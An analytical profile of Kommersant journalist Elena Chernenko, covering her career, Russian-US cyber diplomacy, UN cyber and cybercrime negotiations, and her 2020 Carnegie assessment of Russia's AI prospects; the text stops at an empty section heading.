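# Elena Chernenko on Russia's AI ambitions and on cyber and AI diplomacy

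## Who Elena Chernenko is and the debates they cover

Elena Chernenko is a Russian journalist and special correspondent for the Moscow daily Kommersant who writes on arms control, nuclear non-proliferation and the diplomacy of digital technology. Her work is useful to readers interested in the governance of artificial intelligence (AI) mainly because she reports and analyses Russian positions from close to the officials who hold them. She also expects Russia's aims in AI to resemble its aims in digital technology generally, a field she has followed for well over a decade. Her writing includes a 2018 working paper on rules for cyberspace and a 2020 Carnegie article on Russia's AI goals, written with Nikolai Markotkin. Kommersant's coverage of Russian positions on autonomous weapons is part of the same debates.

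### Career and working method

Chernenko has worked in journalism since 2003, according to PIR Center's *Elena Chernenko*, a short profile by the Moscow research organisation on whose board she sits. Before Kommersant, she worked for Russian Newsweek, the broadcaster Voice of Russia and the newspaper Moskauer Deutsche Zeitung. Track Two's *Elena Chernenko*, a speaker's biography from a group that promotes unofficial diplomacy, lists these employers and a doctorate in history from Moscow State University. She also belongs to the Council on Foreign and Defense Policy (SVOP, its Russian initials), an association of Russian foreign policy specialists. PIR Center's first profile describes her only as a member of the council, while its second, *Chernenko, Elena V*, lists her as a member of the council's board.

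Chernenko gave the fullest account of how she works in a March 2014 interview, PIR Center's *Open Collar with Elena Chernenko*. As a historian she specialised in the study of sources, and she said this helped in her job, where she handles documents and other kinds of information every day. She learned reporting at work, sometimes through serious mistakes. Years before the interview, she phoned the Defence Ministry's press service for a comment. A friendly officer explained everything in detail, with jokes, and she printed his words under his name and post. They had not agreed on how she could use his comments, and she did not yet know what an unattributed comment was. She later heard that his superiors had reprimanded him the next day. She said she had treated quotations with extreme care since then.

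The story helps in judging articles of hers that rely on an unnamed diplomat, as does her remark that not all officials will talk and that those who do tend to love their work and want accounts of it to be accurate. Such officials are good sources on what a ministry wants and how it reasons, but they are less likely to volunteer that the policy is failing. Chernenko, who belonged to the foreign minister's press pool at the time, openly described her work trips as "parquet journalism", a Russian expression for the coverage of official meetings and ceremonies.

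Chernenko's interest in cybersecurity and internet governance began with a book about future cyberwars by Richard Clarke, a former White House official. She called it a scare story and best remembered a passage about a toaster that sets itself on fire. She said she could probably write about the subject every day, but questioned who would read it.

### The PIR Center

The PIR Center is a non-governmental organisation, founded in 1994 under Vladimir Orlov, that studies nuclear non-proliferation, disarmament and global security. Its stated aims include strengthening the place of Russian experts in the world and "defending Russia's national interests at the international level". It took up information security in the late 1990s, when the subject was only starting to reach the Russian security agenda. PIR Center's *Global Internet Governance and International Information Security* says the organisation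 "closely cooperates" in this field with the Foreign Ministry and the ministry's university, MGIMO. Although legally independent, the PIR Center is close to the state in its purposes and contacts.

Chernenko got to know PIR Center properly at its 2012 summer school, a training course in international security. She took leave from Kommersant to attend and told the interviewer she spent it on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and missile defence. That year she also joined a new working group on international information security and global internet governance. PIR Center's *Экспертный совет ПИР-Центра* (July 2015), a membership list, lists her in the group as head of Kommersant's foreign policy desk. Other members of the group came from Microsoft Russia, Cisco, the Russian security company Group-IB, MGIMO and the Foreign Ministry's Diplomatic Academy.

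The group's early plans give an idea of the people she associated with, although PIR Center (2013) did not name her among the participants in the first meeting, on 12 April 2013. Members were to prepare white papers, a glossary of key terms and a forecast of global cyber threats over ten to fifteen years. They also discussed a draft international agreement against cyberattacks on civil nuclear facilities. Oleg Demidov, who coordinated the programme, said the forecast should give Russian state bodies a complete view of likely threats up to at least 2020, with practical recommendations.

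Chernenko has since moved from the expert group to the Executive Board, the organisation's highest governing body. PIR Center's *About PIR Alumni Community* lists eleven board members. The chairman is Evgeny Buzhinskiy, a retired lieutenant-general, and the others include a regional director at the state nuclear corporation Rosatom and a researcher at the academy of the Strategic Missile Forces. Chernenko is the only working newspaper journalist among them.

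She also co-chairs the Trialogue Club International with Buzhinskiy, and already held the post in June 2021, according to a club brochure (Trialogue Club International, 2021). The club has met since 1993, usually four times a year and by invitation only. Its participants are mostly foreign diplomats, military attachés and staff of international organisations in Moscow, and its speakers, according to PIR Center (2025), are leading Russian experts and senior Foreign Ministry officials. In June 2025 Chernenko moderated a session on the future of Russian-American relations, whose guests came from the embassies of the United States, Germany, France and Japan, among others (PIR Center, *The Summer Session of the Trialogue Club International*, 2025). The club meets under the Chatham House rule, so participants, including Chernenko, can use what they hear but cannot say who said it.

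Some of her longest recent pieces are chapters in the *Security Index Yearbook*, which PIR Center publishes with MGIMO. The yearbook's stated purpose is to explain Russia to outsiders, and PIR Center's *Security Index Yearbook by PIR&MGIMO* describes the intended readers as foreign experts and decision makers above all. In the *Security Index Yearbook Introduction*, the editor, not Chernenko, accuses the West of being "hell-bent on demonizing or keeping quiet about" Russian policy. PIR Center's contents list for the 2026–2027 edition shows that Chernenko wrote the chapter on international information security, and that Vadim Kozyulin, a fellow board member, wrote the separate chapter on AI.

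### The letter of February 2022

Chernenko drafted an open letter against the war in Ukraine. By 25 February 2022, the day after Russia began its full-scale invasion, more than 200 journalists had signed it, including some who worked for state outlets. The signatories said there was "no justification for war" and that military action had never been a way to resolve problems, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Foreign Ministry Ousts Leading Journalist From Pool After Anti-War Letter* (2022).

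The Foreign Ministry removed her the same day from its press pool, a group of accredited reporters who follow the foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, and have access to official events and press conferences. Chernenko wrote on Telegram that the stated reason was "unprofessionalism" and that the ministry's spokeswoman, Maria Zakharova, had told her she had "set people up" and was hiding behind their backs. She asked Zakharova not to punish the other signatories. Justice for Journalists' *Elena Chernenko*, an entry in a database of attacks on the press, gives the same reason for her removal and cites the newspaper Novaya Gazeta. Both accounts rely on Chernenko's own statement, so they do not independently confirm each other.

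She lost her accreditation but kept her place in Moscow's foreign policy circles. In December 2022 she and Buzhinskiy moderated a Trialogue Club panel on Russian foreign policy. PIR Center's *Russian Foreign Policy Prospects for 2023 Were Discussed* (2022) lists Yury Gorlatch, a department director at the Foreign Ministry, among the panellists. She also stayed at Kommersant, where in 2024 and 2025 she wrote articles on the UN's cyber negotiations.

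Russia had meanwhile restricted what newspapers could lawfully print. In late February 2022 the media regulator, Roskomnadzor, ordered several outlets to delete material that called the operation an attack, an invasion or a declaration of war. On 4 March President Vladimir Putin signed a law that added Article 207.3 to the Criminal Code. The article punishes spreading "knowingly false information" about the armed forces with up to fifteen years in prison in the gravest cases. Parallel provisions penalise "discrediting" the forces.

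The effect shows in the vocabulary. Kommersant's *NYT узнала об использовании Украиной спутниковых снимков еще до спецоперации* (2026) relays a New York Times report on satellite images that Ukraine received from its allies, and calls the war the "special military operation", the official Russian name. Chernenko, who had written "war" in the letter, uses the official name in the first sentence of an April 2024 chapter, PIR Center's *Russia’s Cyber Diplomacy* (2024).

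A journalist in Moscow who uses other words for the war risks prosecution, so her use of the official phrase and her lack of criticism are weak evidence of what she thinks of the war, or that she has changed her mind. Her later statements on how the war has affected Russian diplomacy therefore need checking against work published outside Russia. She seems to have had more freedom to write about UN negotiations. Her chapter in PIR Center's 2026–2027 yearbook, *International Information Security and Russia's National Interests*, reports results that must have been unwelcome in Moscow, including the 2022 election for the head of the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, which the Russian candidate lost to an American by 25 votes to 139.

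### The terms of the debate

That chapter also explains the vocabulary, beginning with the Russian term *international information security*. A presidential decree of April 2021, which Chernenko quotes, defines it as a state of the global information space in which peace, security and stability prevail on the basis of international law and equal partnership. The definition does not mention computers. *Cybersecurity*, the usual Western term, is narrower. It means protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of systems, networks and data, so that outsiders cannot read or alter the data and the owner can still use them.

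Both terms cover an attack that shuts down a power grid. They differ on other threats, including some that Russia listed in an attachment to its draft UN convention on the subject. One is the spreading of information that harms the "political, social, economic, spiritual, moral, and cultural foundations" of a state. That could include a foreign website's accurate reports of official corruption, even if nobody had hacked anything. Outside analysts consider this breadth central to Russia's position. EU Cyber Direct's *What Does Russia Want in Cyber Diplomacy* says that the pre-eminence of the state is the core of Russia's rhetoric, and that politically active individuals online are seen as a potential threat to the regime's stability.

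The disagreement shaped the UN Convention against Cybercrime, which the General Assembly approved in December 2024. During the negotiations, Russia wanted to criminalise the use of digital technology to incite subversive activity, extremism and terrorism. Western negotiators and non-governmental organisations objected that these terms had no agreed definition and that authoritarian governments could use them against dissent. The final text does not include the provisions. Chernenko sets out both sides in the PIR Center chapter, drawing on her reporting for Kommersant.

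That convention is a treaty, so it binds the states that ratify it, and it enters into force once forty have done so. In the UN's discussions of information and communications technologies (ICTs), a *norm* is a voluntary rule of responsible state behaviour. For example, one norm is that states should not knowingly support ICT activity that intentionally damages another country's critical infrastructure. The norm itself carries no sanction for states that ignore it. In Russian documents, the word also appears in the phrase "principles and norms of international law", where it covers binding rules.

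Russia has wanted a treaty from the start. Its first draft resolution, in 1998, referred to developing "international legal regimes". The United States and other mainly Western countries objected, the drafters changed the phrase to "international principles", and the General Assembly then adopted the text by consensus. Russia presented concepts for a full convention on international information security in 2011, 2021 and 2023, the last together with Belarus, North Korea, Nicaragua and Syria. Chernenko writes that substantive discussion of the convention has not begun. The case for a treaty rests partly on a claim about existing law. Lumiste's *There and back again*, a study in the Polish Yearbook of International Law, describes the Russian view that the UN Charter applies to what states do in cyberspace, but that specialised bodies of law such as the laws of war cannot simply be carried over.

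Most of this argument took place in two UN forums that Russia initiated. The older is the Group of Governmental Experts on ICTs and international security, here called the *cyber GGE*. It was a small body of 15 states, later 20 and then 25. ICT4Peace's *Cyber Security Affairs* dates its first round to 2004–2005 and its second to 2009–2010. The group worked on and off until 2021. Its most important product was a 2015 report with eleven voluntary norms, which Digital Watch's *2015 UN GGE Report* calls "principles". Russia's Foreign Ministry especially valued a passage under which states must substantiate any accusation that another state has organised an attack.

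The *Open-ended Working Group* (OEWG) began in 2019 and was open to every UN member. Companies and non-governmental organisations also took part. The group added detail to the existing norms and in 2024 launched a directory of national contact points for cyber incidents. It finished in mid-2025, and states agreed to replace it with a permanent body.

Chernenko calls the OEWG "more inclusive and democratic" than its predecessor. It was certainly more inclusive, but "democratic" is a more loaded word, because EU Cyber Direct identifies the "democratisation" of international relations as a theme of Russian rhetoric and gives Moscow's advocacy of the OEWG as an example. Elsewhere in the chapter, Chernenko usually attributes official views with phrases such as "Russian authorities believe", but here she uses the word in her own voice.

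States discuss military AI in a separate forum. The talks cover *lethal autonomous weapons systems* (LAWS), which are weapons that select and attack targets without further human action, though states have never agreed on a definition. They are held under the 1980 *Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (CCW), a treaty whose protocols restrict particular kinds of arms, such as blinding lasers. Since 2017 the talks have taken place in another group of governmental experts, here called the *LAWS expert group*. This group is separate from the cyber GGE, but diplomats and newspapers may call either one "the GGE".

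## Rules for cyberspace between Russia and the United States

Chernenko's fullest proposals for cyber rules appeared in 2018, in a working paper for the Council of Councils, a network of policy institutes run by the US Council on Foreign Relations. She wrote the paper, *Increasing International Cooperation in Cybersecurity and Adapting Cyber Norms*, with Oleg Demidov and Fyodor Lukyanov, who edits the journal *Russia in Global Affairs*. They think cyber threats are varied, often hit private companies and come from criminals as well as states. They open the paper by rejecting what they call a common misperception, that the main danger is a massive state attack on a power grid or similar target. Their main examples date from 2017. The WannaCry ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, cost an estimated $1 billion or more, and the NotPetya malware cost the shipping company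 Maersk up to $300 million. Yet they close by warning of a "cyber Pearl Harbor", which is close to the scenario they play down at the start.

The paper contains nine recommendations, six of them for that year:

- Russia and the United States should restart their dialogue on cyber issues.
- The cyber GGE, which had failed to agree on a new report in June 2017, should meet again, and the General Assembly should endorse its 2015 norms in a resolution, preferably with all five permanent members of the Security Council as co-authors.
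- States should have to report software flaws to whoever can fix them.
- Regional bodies, governments and companies should release their own draft rules, so that others can look for common ground.
- Talks should begin on a global cybercrime convention, since Russia and China had stayed out of the Council of Europe's 2001 Budapest Convention.
- Engineers and governments should update core internet protocols to make attacks easier to trace.

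The paper's five-year goals were an international cyber court and a ban on cyber weapons that operate without human involvement. Its ten-year goals were a binding UN convention on cybercrime and a universal code of conduct for states.

The programme does not simply reflect Moscow's position. The duty to report flaws would constrain Russian intelligence agencies as much as American ones, and the authors write that flaws have leaked from the security agencies of several cyber powers, including Russia. They describe both positions on whether cyberspace needs a new treaty but do not choose between them. Their ten-year goal is closer to the Russian position, but their proposed first step, a non-binding resolution, was one that Western governments could accept.

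### The case for a narrow deal

Chernenko and her colleagues recommend a limited agreement between Russia and the United States, covering only dangerous military activities in cyberspace and similar to the US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972. Critics in 2018 thought that an agreement with Moscow was impossible after the accusations of Russian interference in the 2016 US election. Chernenko and her colleagues respond that in 2015 the Obama administration was close to imposing broad sanctions on China over the theft of industrial secrets, but Barack Obama and Xi Jinping instead signed an agreement limited to economic espionage.

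Chernenko (2018) gave another reason for urgency in *Cyber Space*, a memo written before that July's Helsinki summit. A third party could attack critical infrastructure in one country and make the other look responsible, and both countries' doctrines allow a military response to a major cyberattack. This is a good argument for keeping lines of communication open, even between governments that completely distrust each other, but a weaker one for expecting either to keep a promise.

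The 2015 agreement between the United States and China is a poor model for one with Russia. It dealt with stealing trade secrets for commercial gain, which the United States said it did not do, so Washington gave up little by signing. Washington also had leverage over China as a large trading partner. The dispute with Russia concerned elections, military networks and political influence, where both governments wanted to keep their intelligence services free to act, and Washington had already imposed sanctions over Ukraine. Chernenko and colleagues write that the agreement with China "sharply curtailed" Chinese attacks, but they give no figures. Even if attacks did fall, that would not show that a similar promise on elections could work. A company can often establish that someone has stolen its designs, but governments do not agree on what counts as interference in an election.

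The 1972 agreement has a different weakness as a model. It set rules for warships and aircraft operating close to each other, such as keeping clear and not simulating attacks, without limiting the size of either fleet. A warship is visible and flies a flag, and both crews witness the same encounter, whereas a network intruder hides, may go unnoticed for months and can work through computers in a third country. Naval captains also usually want to avoid a collision, while an intruder intends to break in. The practice of discussing incidents carries over best. Such talks could help when a third party had staged an attack and both governments wanted to establish what had happened, but they would help much less when one of the two had carried out the attack and denied it.

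### A cyber court and a ban on automatic retaliation

The proposed court is meant to address the attribution problem. It would hear only disputes between governments. One state would present evidence that another had hacked it, the accused state would respond, and independent experts would try to verify the claims. Chernenko and colleagues thought the court could settle the dispute over the 2016 election.

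The court could have difficulty obtaining evidence. According to PONARS Eurasia's *Hacks, Leaks and Disruptions*, a summary of a 2018 collection to which Chernenko contributed, a chapter by Sven Herpig and Thomas Reinhold says that some of the information that would support an attribution cannot be shared without exposing an intelligence operation. A state with a strong case might therefore prefer not to bring it. The accused would also have to accept the court's jurisdiction, and the working paper does not explain why a guilty government would do so.

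The ban on autonomous cyber weapons goes back to a 2014 article by Demidov and Chernenko in PIR Center's journal *Security Index*. The article is about MonsterMind, a secret US programme that the former intelligence contractor Edward Snowden had described to *Wired* magazine. According to Snowden, the system would detect cyberattacks on the United States and strike back without a human decision. Demidov and Chernenko imagine terrorists in the Middle East who disable an American dam and leave traces that lead to a server in the Russian city of Omsk. Under the agreements then in force, American officials would contact their Russian counterparts before deciding how to respond, but MonsterMind would strike back without this contact.

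This is the best-argued of the proposals because it recognizes that automation removes the time for someone to make a phone call. The paper argued that it was too late to ban cyber weapons altogether but still possible to prevent their automated use. It cited the nuclear precedent, in which people had corrected false alarms from automatic missile-warning systems at the last moment.

They also conceded that, for the engineers who build these systems, the line between "proactive defence" and attack is far from obvious, since effective defence can involve scanning other people's networks for weaknesses. This makes a ban hard to write. Verifying it would be harder still, because an outsider who sees a counterattack cannot tell whether a person approved it. The working paper suggests the LAWS expert group as a forum for the ban but does not resolve either problem.

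### Three attempts at cooperation

Chernenko returned to relations with Washington in the April 2024 yearbook chapter *Russia's Cyber Diplomacy*. She counts three attempts at cooperation in a decade and concludes that the most successful, in 2021, was an aberration. The chapter's page on PIR Center's website has no byline, but the center's contents list names her as the author.

The first attempt came in June 2013, when Vladimir Putin and Barack Obama agreed on three channels of communication. One linked the two countries' computer emergency response teams, and another linked the Kremlin and the White House. The third used the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which the two countries had set up in 1987 to notify each other of missile tests. A working group was to meet twice a year. Demidov and Chernenko reported in 2014 that the negotiations had taken almost two years, largely because the two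 sides disagreed over a few words. The Americans wanted to discuss threats *to* ICTs, meaning attacks on systems, while the Russians wanted to discuss threats *in the use of* ICTs, which could include content. The final text included both phrases. The working group met once, in November 2013, before Washington froze its parent commission because of the conflict in Ukraine.

The channels survived, but it is hard to say how useful they were. Andrey Krutskikh, then the Kremlin's envoy on information security, told Kommersant in 2014 that they had proved effective, including during preparations for the Sochi Olympics. But Chernenko wrote in her 2018 memo that there was little information about their efficiency, and her 2024 chapter is no more definite.

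The second attempt lasted a few days. Putin and Donald Trump agreed in Hamburg in July 2017 to restart the working group, and Trump tweeted about an "impenetrable Cyber Security unit". After harsh criticism from members of Congress, he tweeted that it could not happen.

The third followed the Geneva summit of June 2021, where Joe Biden asked Putin to act against ransomware gangs and gave him a list of 16 infrastructure sectors that should be off limits. By September the two countries were again cooperating under their 1999 treaty on legal assistance, and Russian investigators were receiving American evidence. In January 2022 the Federal Security Service (FSB) arrested several members of the REvil ransomware gang. The Conversation's *How the Biden administration is making gains in an uphill battle* called this a dramatic shift in Russia's response to criminal attacks on US targets.

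The REvil arrests show that Moscow could act when it chose to, but it is less certain that they marked a change of policy. An article on the legal website Just Security describes a system in which criminals who serve the Russian regime's interests are protected, while others may be prosecuted. The arrests fit both that account and Chernenko's. The war began six weeks later, before there was time to find out which was right.

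The chapter also misdates an earlier offer by Putin. It places the offer in September 2021, "when Donald Trump was still in office", but Trump had left office that January. The chapter's own quotation box gives 25 September 2020, and Russian deputy foreign minister Oleg Syromolotov also dated the offer to September 2020 in remarks to TASS, the state news agency. The offer therefore came before the Geneva summit and did not result from the thaw.

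Putin proposed a regular high-level dialogue, working communication channels, an agreement on preventing cyber incidents modelled on the 1972 one, and mutual guarantees against interference in internal affairs, including elections. He also called on all states to pledge not to strike first with ICTs. Chernenko writes that the channels seemed to work better in late 2021, but the full dialogue never took place. She found no public evidence that officials had seriously considered the incidents agreement. Washington rejected the guarantees because it expected Russia to admit to interfering in 2016 and did not think such a pledge "implementable and verifiable". Her account supports the main objection to the narrow deal she recommended in 2018.

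### Reporting the thaw

Chernenko also covered the thaw for Kommersant as it happened. Her October 2021 article "Двоичный кодекс" ("Binary Code") described a joint resolution that Russia and the United States were about to submit to the UN General Assembly. A forum user, Tomasz (2021), reposted it in English as *Binary code*, with her name at the end. Kommersant had obtained the unpublished draft, so she could examine its wording as well as report what diplomats said about it.

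The article quotes Krutskikh, who called the resolution a "historic moment", and reports that his American counterpart, Michele Markoff, presented it mainly as a call to observe the existing norms. According to Chernenko, the two sides compromised on a draft that endorses voluntary norms and adds that states could develop binding ones later if necessary. She also explains that Washington opposed a treaty because it might take years to negotiate and be out of date by the time it was finished.

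In the article, she called the draft "a real diplomatic breakthrough". The resolution attracted 55 co-sponsors, and the General Assembly adopted it without a vote that December. In 2024 she was less enthusiastic about it and noted that US officials thought Krutskikh had overstated its importance. Some had been critical from the start. The Russian journalists Andrei Soldatov and Irina Borogan, in CEPA's *Giving the Kremlin a Cybergift*, called the initiative essentially Russian and saw the détente as an American gift to Moscow.

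The yearbook chapter relies on this newspaper work. Its notes cite "Ось против зла" ("Axis Against Evil", September 2021) for the revived contacts between the emergency response teams, and "Манхэттенские проекты" ("Manhattan Projects", November 2022) for the return to rival UN resolutions. This gives the chapter detail that official statements lack, but Chernenko is the only source for some of its claims.

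She is also willing to side with officials. When Artur Lyukmanov, who succeeded Krutskikh, told *Newsweek* in September 2023 that dialogue was the right way to prevent escalation, she wrote that he "rightly pointed out" this and that "we tend to agree" with him. In the same interview, which the Russian Foreign Ministry (2023) published, Lyukmanov warned that Russia would respond to a devastating attack on its critical information infrastructure. When Russia and China declared that they opposed the militarisation of ICTs, however, Chernenko added that both "have advanced military cyber capabilities".

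### After February 2022

The United States suspended the consultations after the invasion. Oleg Khramov, who had led the Russian side, told Kommersant in December 2025 that Washington had left the working group in March 2022, according to TASS's *US not cooperating with Russia’s Security Council on cybersecurity since 2022*. Interfax's *Russia-U.S. cybersecurity cooperation could resume with relevant resolve from Washington* (2025) quotes him as saying that work could resume under the 1999 treaty if the Americans wanted it. Some unofficial contact continued after the break, and NTI's *Reducing Cyber Risks to Nuclear Weapons* (2023) presents proposals from a dialogue between American and Russian experts that grew out of talks in Moscow in 2019. Khramov's account is consistent with Chernenko's 2024 prediction that meaningful official cooperation was unlikely before the end of the war.

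Russia turned to other partners, signing information security agreements with Armenia and Azerbaijan in 2022 and with Zimbabwe in 2023. In March 2023, Putin and Xi issued a joint statement supporting a universal legal instrument. But when Russia submitted its concept for a UN convention on international information security that May, none of the other BRICS states (then Brazil, India, China and South Africa) co-sponsored it.

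Chernenko offers two explanations. Brazil, India and South Africa regulate online content much less tightly than Russia and China do, and they are less willing to back ideas that the West would see as a provocation. These are convincing for those three countries but do not explain China's position, since it had co-authored a similar proposal with Russia through the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation. Part of the reason may be that China was promoting its own data security initiative. Chernenko acknowledges that BRICS declarations have mentioned cybersecurity almost every year since 2011 with few practical results.

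### What became of the recommendations

The proposal for a cybercrime convention has advanced the furthest. Legucka (2018) reported in *Rosja wobec globalnych regulacji działalności w cyberprzestrzeni* that the General Assembly adopted two Russian-initiated resolutions over Western opposition in December 2018, one on state behaviour and one on cybercrime. The cybercrime resolution helped lead to the 2024 convention, whose final text largely follows the Budapest Convention rather than Russia's draft, according to Pavlova, Painter and Ashton-Hart (2026) in *Has Russia Overplayed Its Hand in UN Cyber Negotiations?*, published on the American website Lawfare.

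By May 2026, 74 states had signed the convention, but only Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam had ratified it, far too few for it to enter into force. The working paper had argued that a cyber regime works only if all major powers take part. Pavlova and colleagues think the United States is unlikely to sign, and point out that most of the electronic evidence investigators need is under the jurisdiction of the United States and a few of its allies.

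Russia already wants to extend the convention. Talks on an additional protocol begin in Vienna in January 2027, according to a TASS report in ComNews (November 2026). Grigory Lukyantsev of the Foreign Ministry listed offences he said the protocol should cover, including extremist activity, organising mass unrest, the "rehabilitation of Nazism" and the unlawful use of AI. Several of these resemble the provisions negotiators left out of the convention in 2024.

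The cyber GGE did meet again, and in 2021 both it and the OEWG adopted consensus reports. That year's joint resolution came closest to the endorsement by all the major powers that the working paper had recommended. The OEWG's permanent successor, the Global Mechanism, held its first substantive meeting in New York in July 2026. Pavlova and Painter (2025), in *The UN’s Permanent Process on Cybersecurity Faces an Uphill Battle*, had warned that the consensus behind it might hide divisions and end in deadlock. *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*, a summary by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, records procedural disputes over which outside organisations could attend and how the chair had chosen the heads of two thematic groups.

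The proposals that depended on attribution have made the least progress. There is no cyber court and no ban on autonomous cyber weapons, and reporting software flaws remains a voluntary norm. At the July 2026 meeting, states complained that governments were using proxies so they could deny involvement. Pavlova and colleagues write that negotiators, at China's insistence, removed a paragraph on states' responsibility for proxies on their territory from the OEWG's final report. The need for limits on automation has also grown. Delegates in New York described AI as a tool that automates the search for vulnerabilities and speeds up attacks.

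### The dispute over a treaty

Pavlova and colleagues see the Russian initiatives as an attempt to give governments control over online information and to hold back Western technology. They argue that Russia has been good at starting UN negotiations but poor at determining their results. They also doubt that binding rules would change anything, because Russia already breaks binding rules, and they fear that a new treaty would cast doubt on whether existing law, such as the Geneva Conventions, applies in cyberspace. Another common objection, shared by the Council on Foreign Relations, is that a convention would take years and set back work on the norms that states have already accepted.

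These critics are not neutral. Christopher Painter was the State Department's first cyber diplomat, and Nick Ashton-Hart represented a technology industry group in the cybercrime negotiations. But they also accept that no major power with offensive capabilities wants limits on its freedom of action, and they criticize Western governments for leaving Russia's proposal as the only one under discussion.

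Lyukmanov replied in the *Newsweek* interview that security in a borderless domain is not for "two or twenty countries" to decide. He recalled that Washington had at first rejected even voluntary commitments and later accepted them, and he called mandatory rules the next step. Russian diplomats argued similarly at the UN in March 2023 that a small group of states had once opposed a cybercrime convention too, and that everyone was now negotiating one. This is plausible as a prediction about procedure, since a simple majority could start talks and many states voted for both the Russian and the French proposals on the new permanent body, even though the two partly contradicted each other.

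It does not answer the objection about compliance, which is ultimately about attribution. Russia's concept would rule out unsubstantiated accusations, and Pavlova and colleagues expect it to set a standard of proof so high that states could use it to avoid responsibility. The 2018 working paper at least proposed a court to decide when an accusation had been proved. Without a court, the accused government could keep calling the evidence insufficient.

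## The 2020 Carnegie analysis of Russia's AI goals

In August 2020 Chernenko and Nikolai Markotkin assessed Russia's prospects in AI in *Developing Artificial Intelligence in Russia*, published by the Carnegie Endowment. They concluded that Russia had essentially no chance of catching up with the United States and China, even if it made AI its highest priority, but that with good investment it could become a serious player and lead locally in certain areas. Their forecast that Russia would not catch up has held up well. Russia has come closest to fulfilling the more hopeful part of the forecast in military drones, though not in the way they expected.

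### A strategy drafted by companies

Russia adopted its national AI strategy in October 2019, later than most large countries. The strategy aimed to improve Russia's position significantly by 2024, and to close the gap with developed countries and take the lead in some fields of AI by 2030. Its measures included supporting research, teaching AI at every level of education, improving access to data and loosening rules for technologies such as driverless cars. On military aims, the document mentioned only "guaranteeing national security".

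Sberbank, the state-owned bank headed by German Gref, coordinated the drafting. The internet companies Yandex and Mail.ru Group and the energy company Gazprom Neft also took part. In November 2019 the companies formed an alliance to promote Russian AI and lobby for simpler rules. Markotkin and Chernenko inferred that the driving force would be commercial and would come from large companies rather than start-ups.

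The word "commercial" needs qualifying because most of the money was to come from the state and a bank it owned. Sberbank's road map, prepared under a government contract, planned spending of 244 billion roubles through 2024, including 112 billion from Sberbank and 91 billion from the federal budget, together 83% of the total.

The companies have kept some influence. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, a study by the Washington research institute CSIS, reports that the alliance co-wrote a 2025 draft plan for AI regulation that favoured companies' interests in data access and reduced liability. But in February 2026 President Vladimir Putin created a presidential AI commission that includes the defence minister and the head of the FSB as well as company representatives. Large companies still do much of the AI work, but under closer supervision than the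 2020 article anticipated.

### What the indicators could show

Markotkin and Chernenko distrusted international AI rankings, which used different methods and often omitted Russia, so they looked at separate indicators instead. At the time, Russia had three of the world's 500 most powerful supercomputers, compared with 228 in China, 117 in the United States and 29 in Japan. The company database Tracxn listed 168 AI start-ups in Russia, 6,903 in the United States and 1,013 in China. Sixteen Russian universities were among the 684 best for computer science, including two in the top hundred.

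The conclusion that Russia was far behind relies heavily on the supercomputer count, because training AI models takes a great deal of computing power. The count is a crude measure, since it ignores the size of the machines and many supercomputers do other work, such as weather forecasting. It also put China well ahead of the United States, while the start-up count did the reverse. But Russia had about one-fortieth of the American total on both measures, so either one supports the conclusion.

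The authors thought the start-up figures were somewhat exaggerated, since the list included companies that were twenty or thirty years old. If the figures for other countries were exaggerated to a similar degree, the ratios between countries would still be about right. A larger problem, as the authors point out, is that start-ups are a poor measure of AI work in a country where established companies dominate the field. The road map counted 400 Russian companies working on AI.

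The evidence for optimism was weaker. Microsoft found that 30% of Russian companies were actively implementing AI, the highest share of any country in its survey, against an average of 22.3%. Markotkin and Chernenko called this a competitive advantage. But companies can use AI developed elsewhere, so the figure shows demand for the technology and is little evidence of Russia's ability to produce it. Markotkin and Chernenko also said Russian companies were at the forefront of driverless vehicles, though they cited an index that ranked Russia 22nd of 25 countries for readiness.

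### The money in dollars

The article gives the Russian plan in roubles and most of the foreign sums in dollars. It gives the value of one military tender in both currencies, as 387.751 million roubles and $5.3 million, which implies a rate of about 73.2 roubles to the dollar. At that rate, 244 billion roubles comes to $3.3 billion.

| Plan cited in 2020 | Amount in dollars | Period |
|---|---|---|
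| Russia, whole road map | 3.3 billion | through 2024 |
| Russia, federal budget only | 1.2 billion | through 2024 |
| Germany | 3.3 billion | through 2025 |
| United Kingdom | 1.3 billion | announced in 2018 |
| United States, government AI research | 4.9 billion | 2020 alone |

Markotkin and Chernenko wrote that the Russian budget was "quite comparable" to those of other technologically advanced countries. The totals support this, but the Russian total already included Sberbank's investment, whereas they expected private investors to add similar amounts to the British and German sums. The Russian federal contribution alone was slightly below the British figure and less than two-fifths of the German one.

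The gap with the United States was much wider. The whole Russian plan averaged about $670 million a year from 2020 to 2024, roughly a seventh of what the US government allocated to AI research in 2020. American venture investors had put another $8 billion or more into AI start-ups in 2018. Programmers cost less in Moscow than in California, which narrows the gap somewhat, but imported chips do not cost less in Russia.

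These were also plans rather than actual spending. Sberbank had developed a separate proposal for a 120 billion rouble federal AI project, and the authors admitted there was "some confusion" over how the programmes fitted together. *Putin Wants Russia to Win the Artificial Intelligence Race*, a Moscow Times opinion article from around 2023, puts the federal allocation at 66 billion roubles, well below the 91 billion in the road map.

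### Military strength on the officials' word

The authors judged the military sector one of the strongest in Russian AI. They acknowledged that secrecy made this hard to assess and relied mainly on public statements. Officials had repeatedly said that the armed forces had a full range of AI-based weapons. Putin had announced Poseidon, an uncrewed underwater vehicle that can carry nuclear weapons. The state corporation Rostec said several subsidiaries, including Kalashnikov, were developing AI-related arms. The military had tested drones in Syria, and a general put its stock at more than 1,900 in 2018.

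Such statements by officials are reasonable evidence of what the Defence Ministry wanted and which organisations were working on it. They cannot establish that the weapons worked, because the officials had reason to impress foreign governments and the Russian public. A count of drones does not measure AI either, since a person can fly a drone by remote control.

In an April 2020 tender, the ministry offered $5.3 million for research on an "experimental model" for developing and training neural networks for a new generation of military systems. This suggests that at least part of the work was at an early stage while officials were describing finished weapons.

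The article's only independent judgement came from Roger McDermott of the Jamestown Foundation, an American research group. He believed that command systems shown at a 2019 exercise gave Russia a strategic advantage over NATO in decision-making speed. An exercise is a poor test of such an advantage. According to CSIS, early assessments of Russia's performance in Ukraine found rigid institutions and technology that underperformed.

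### The revised strategy

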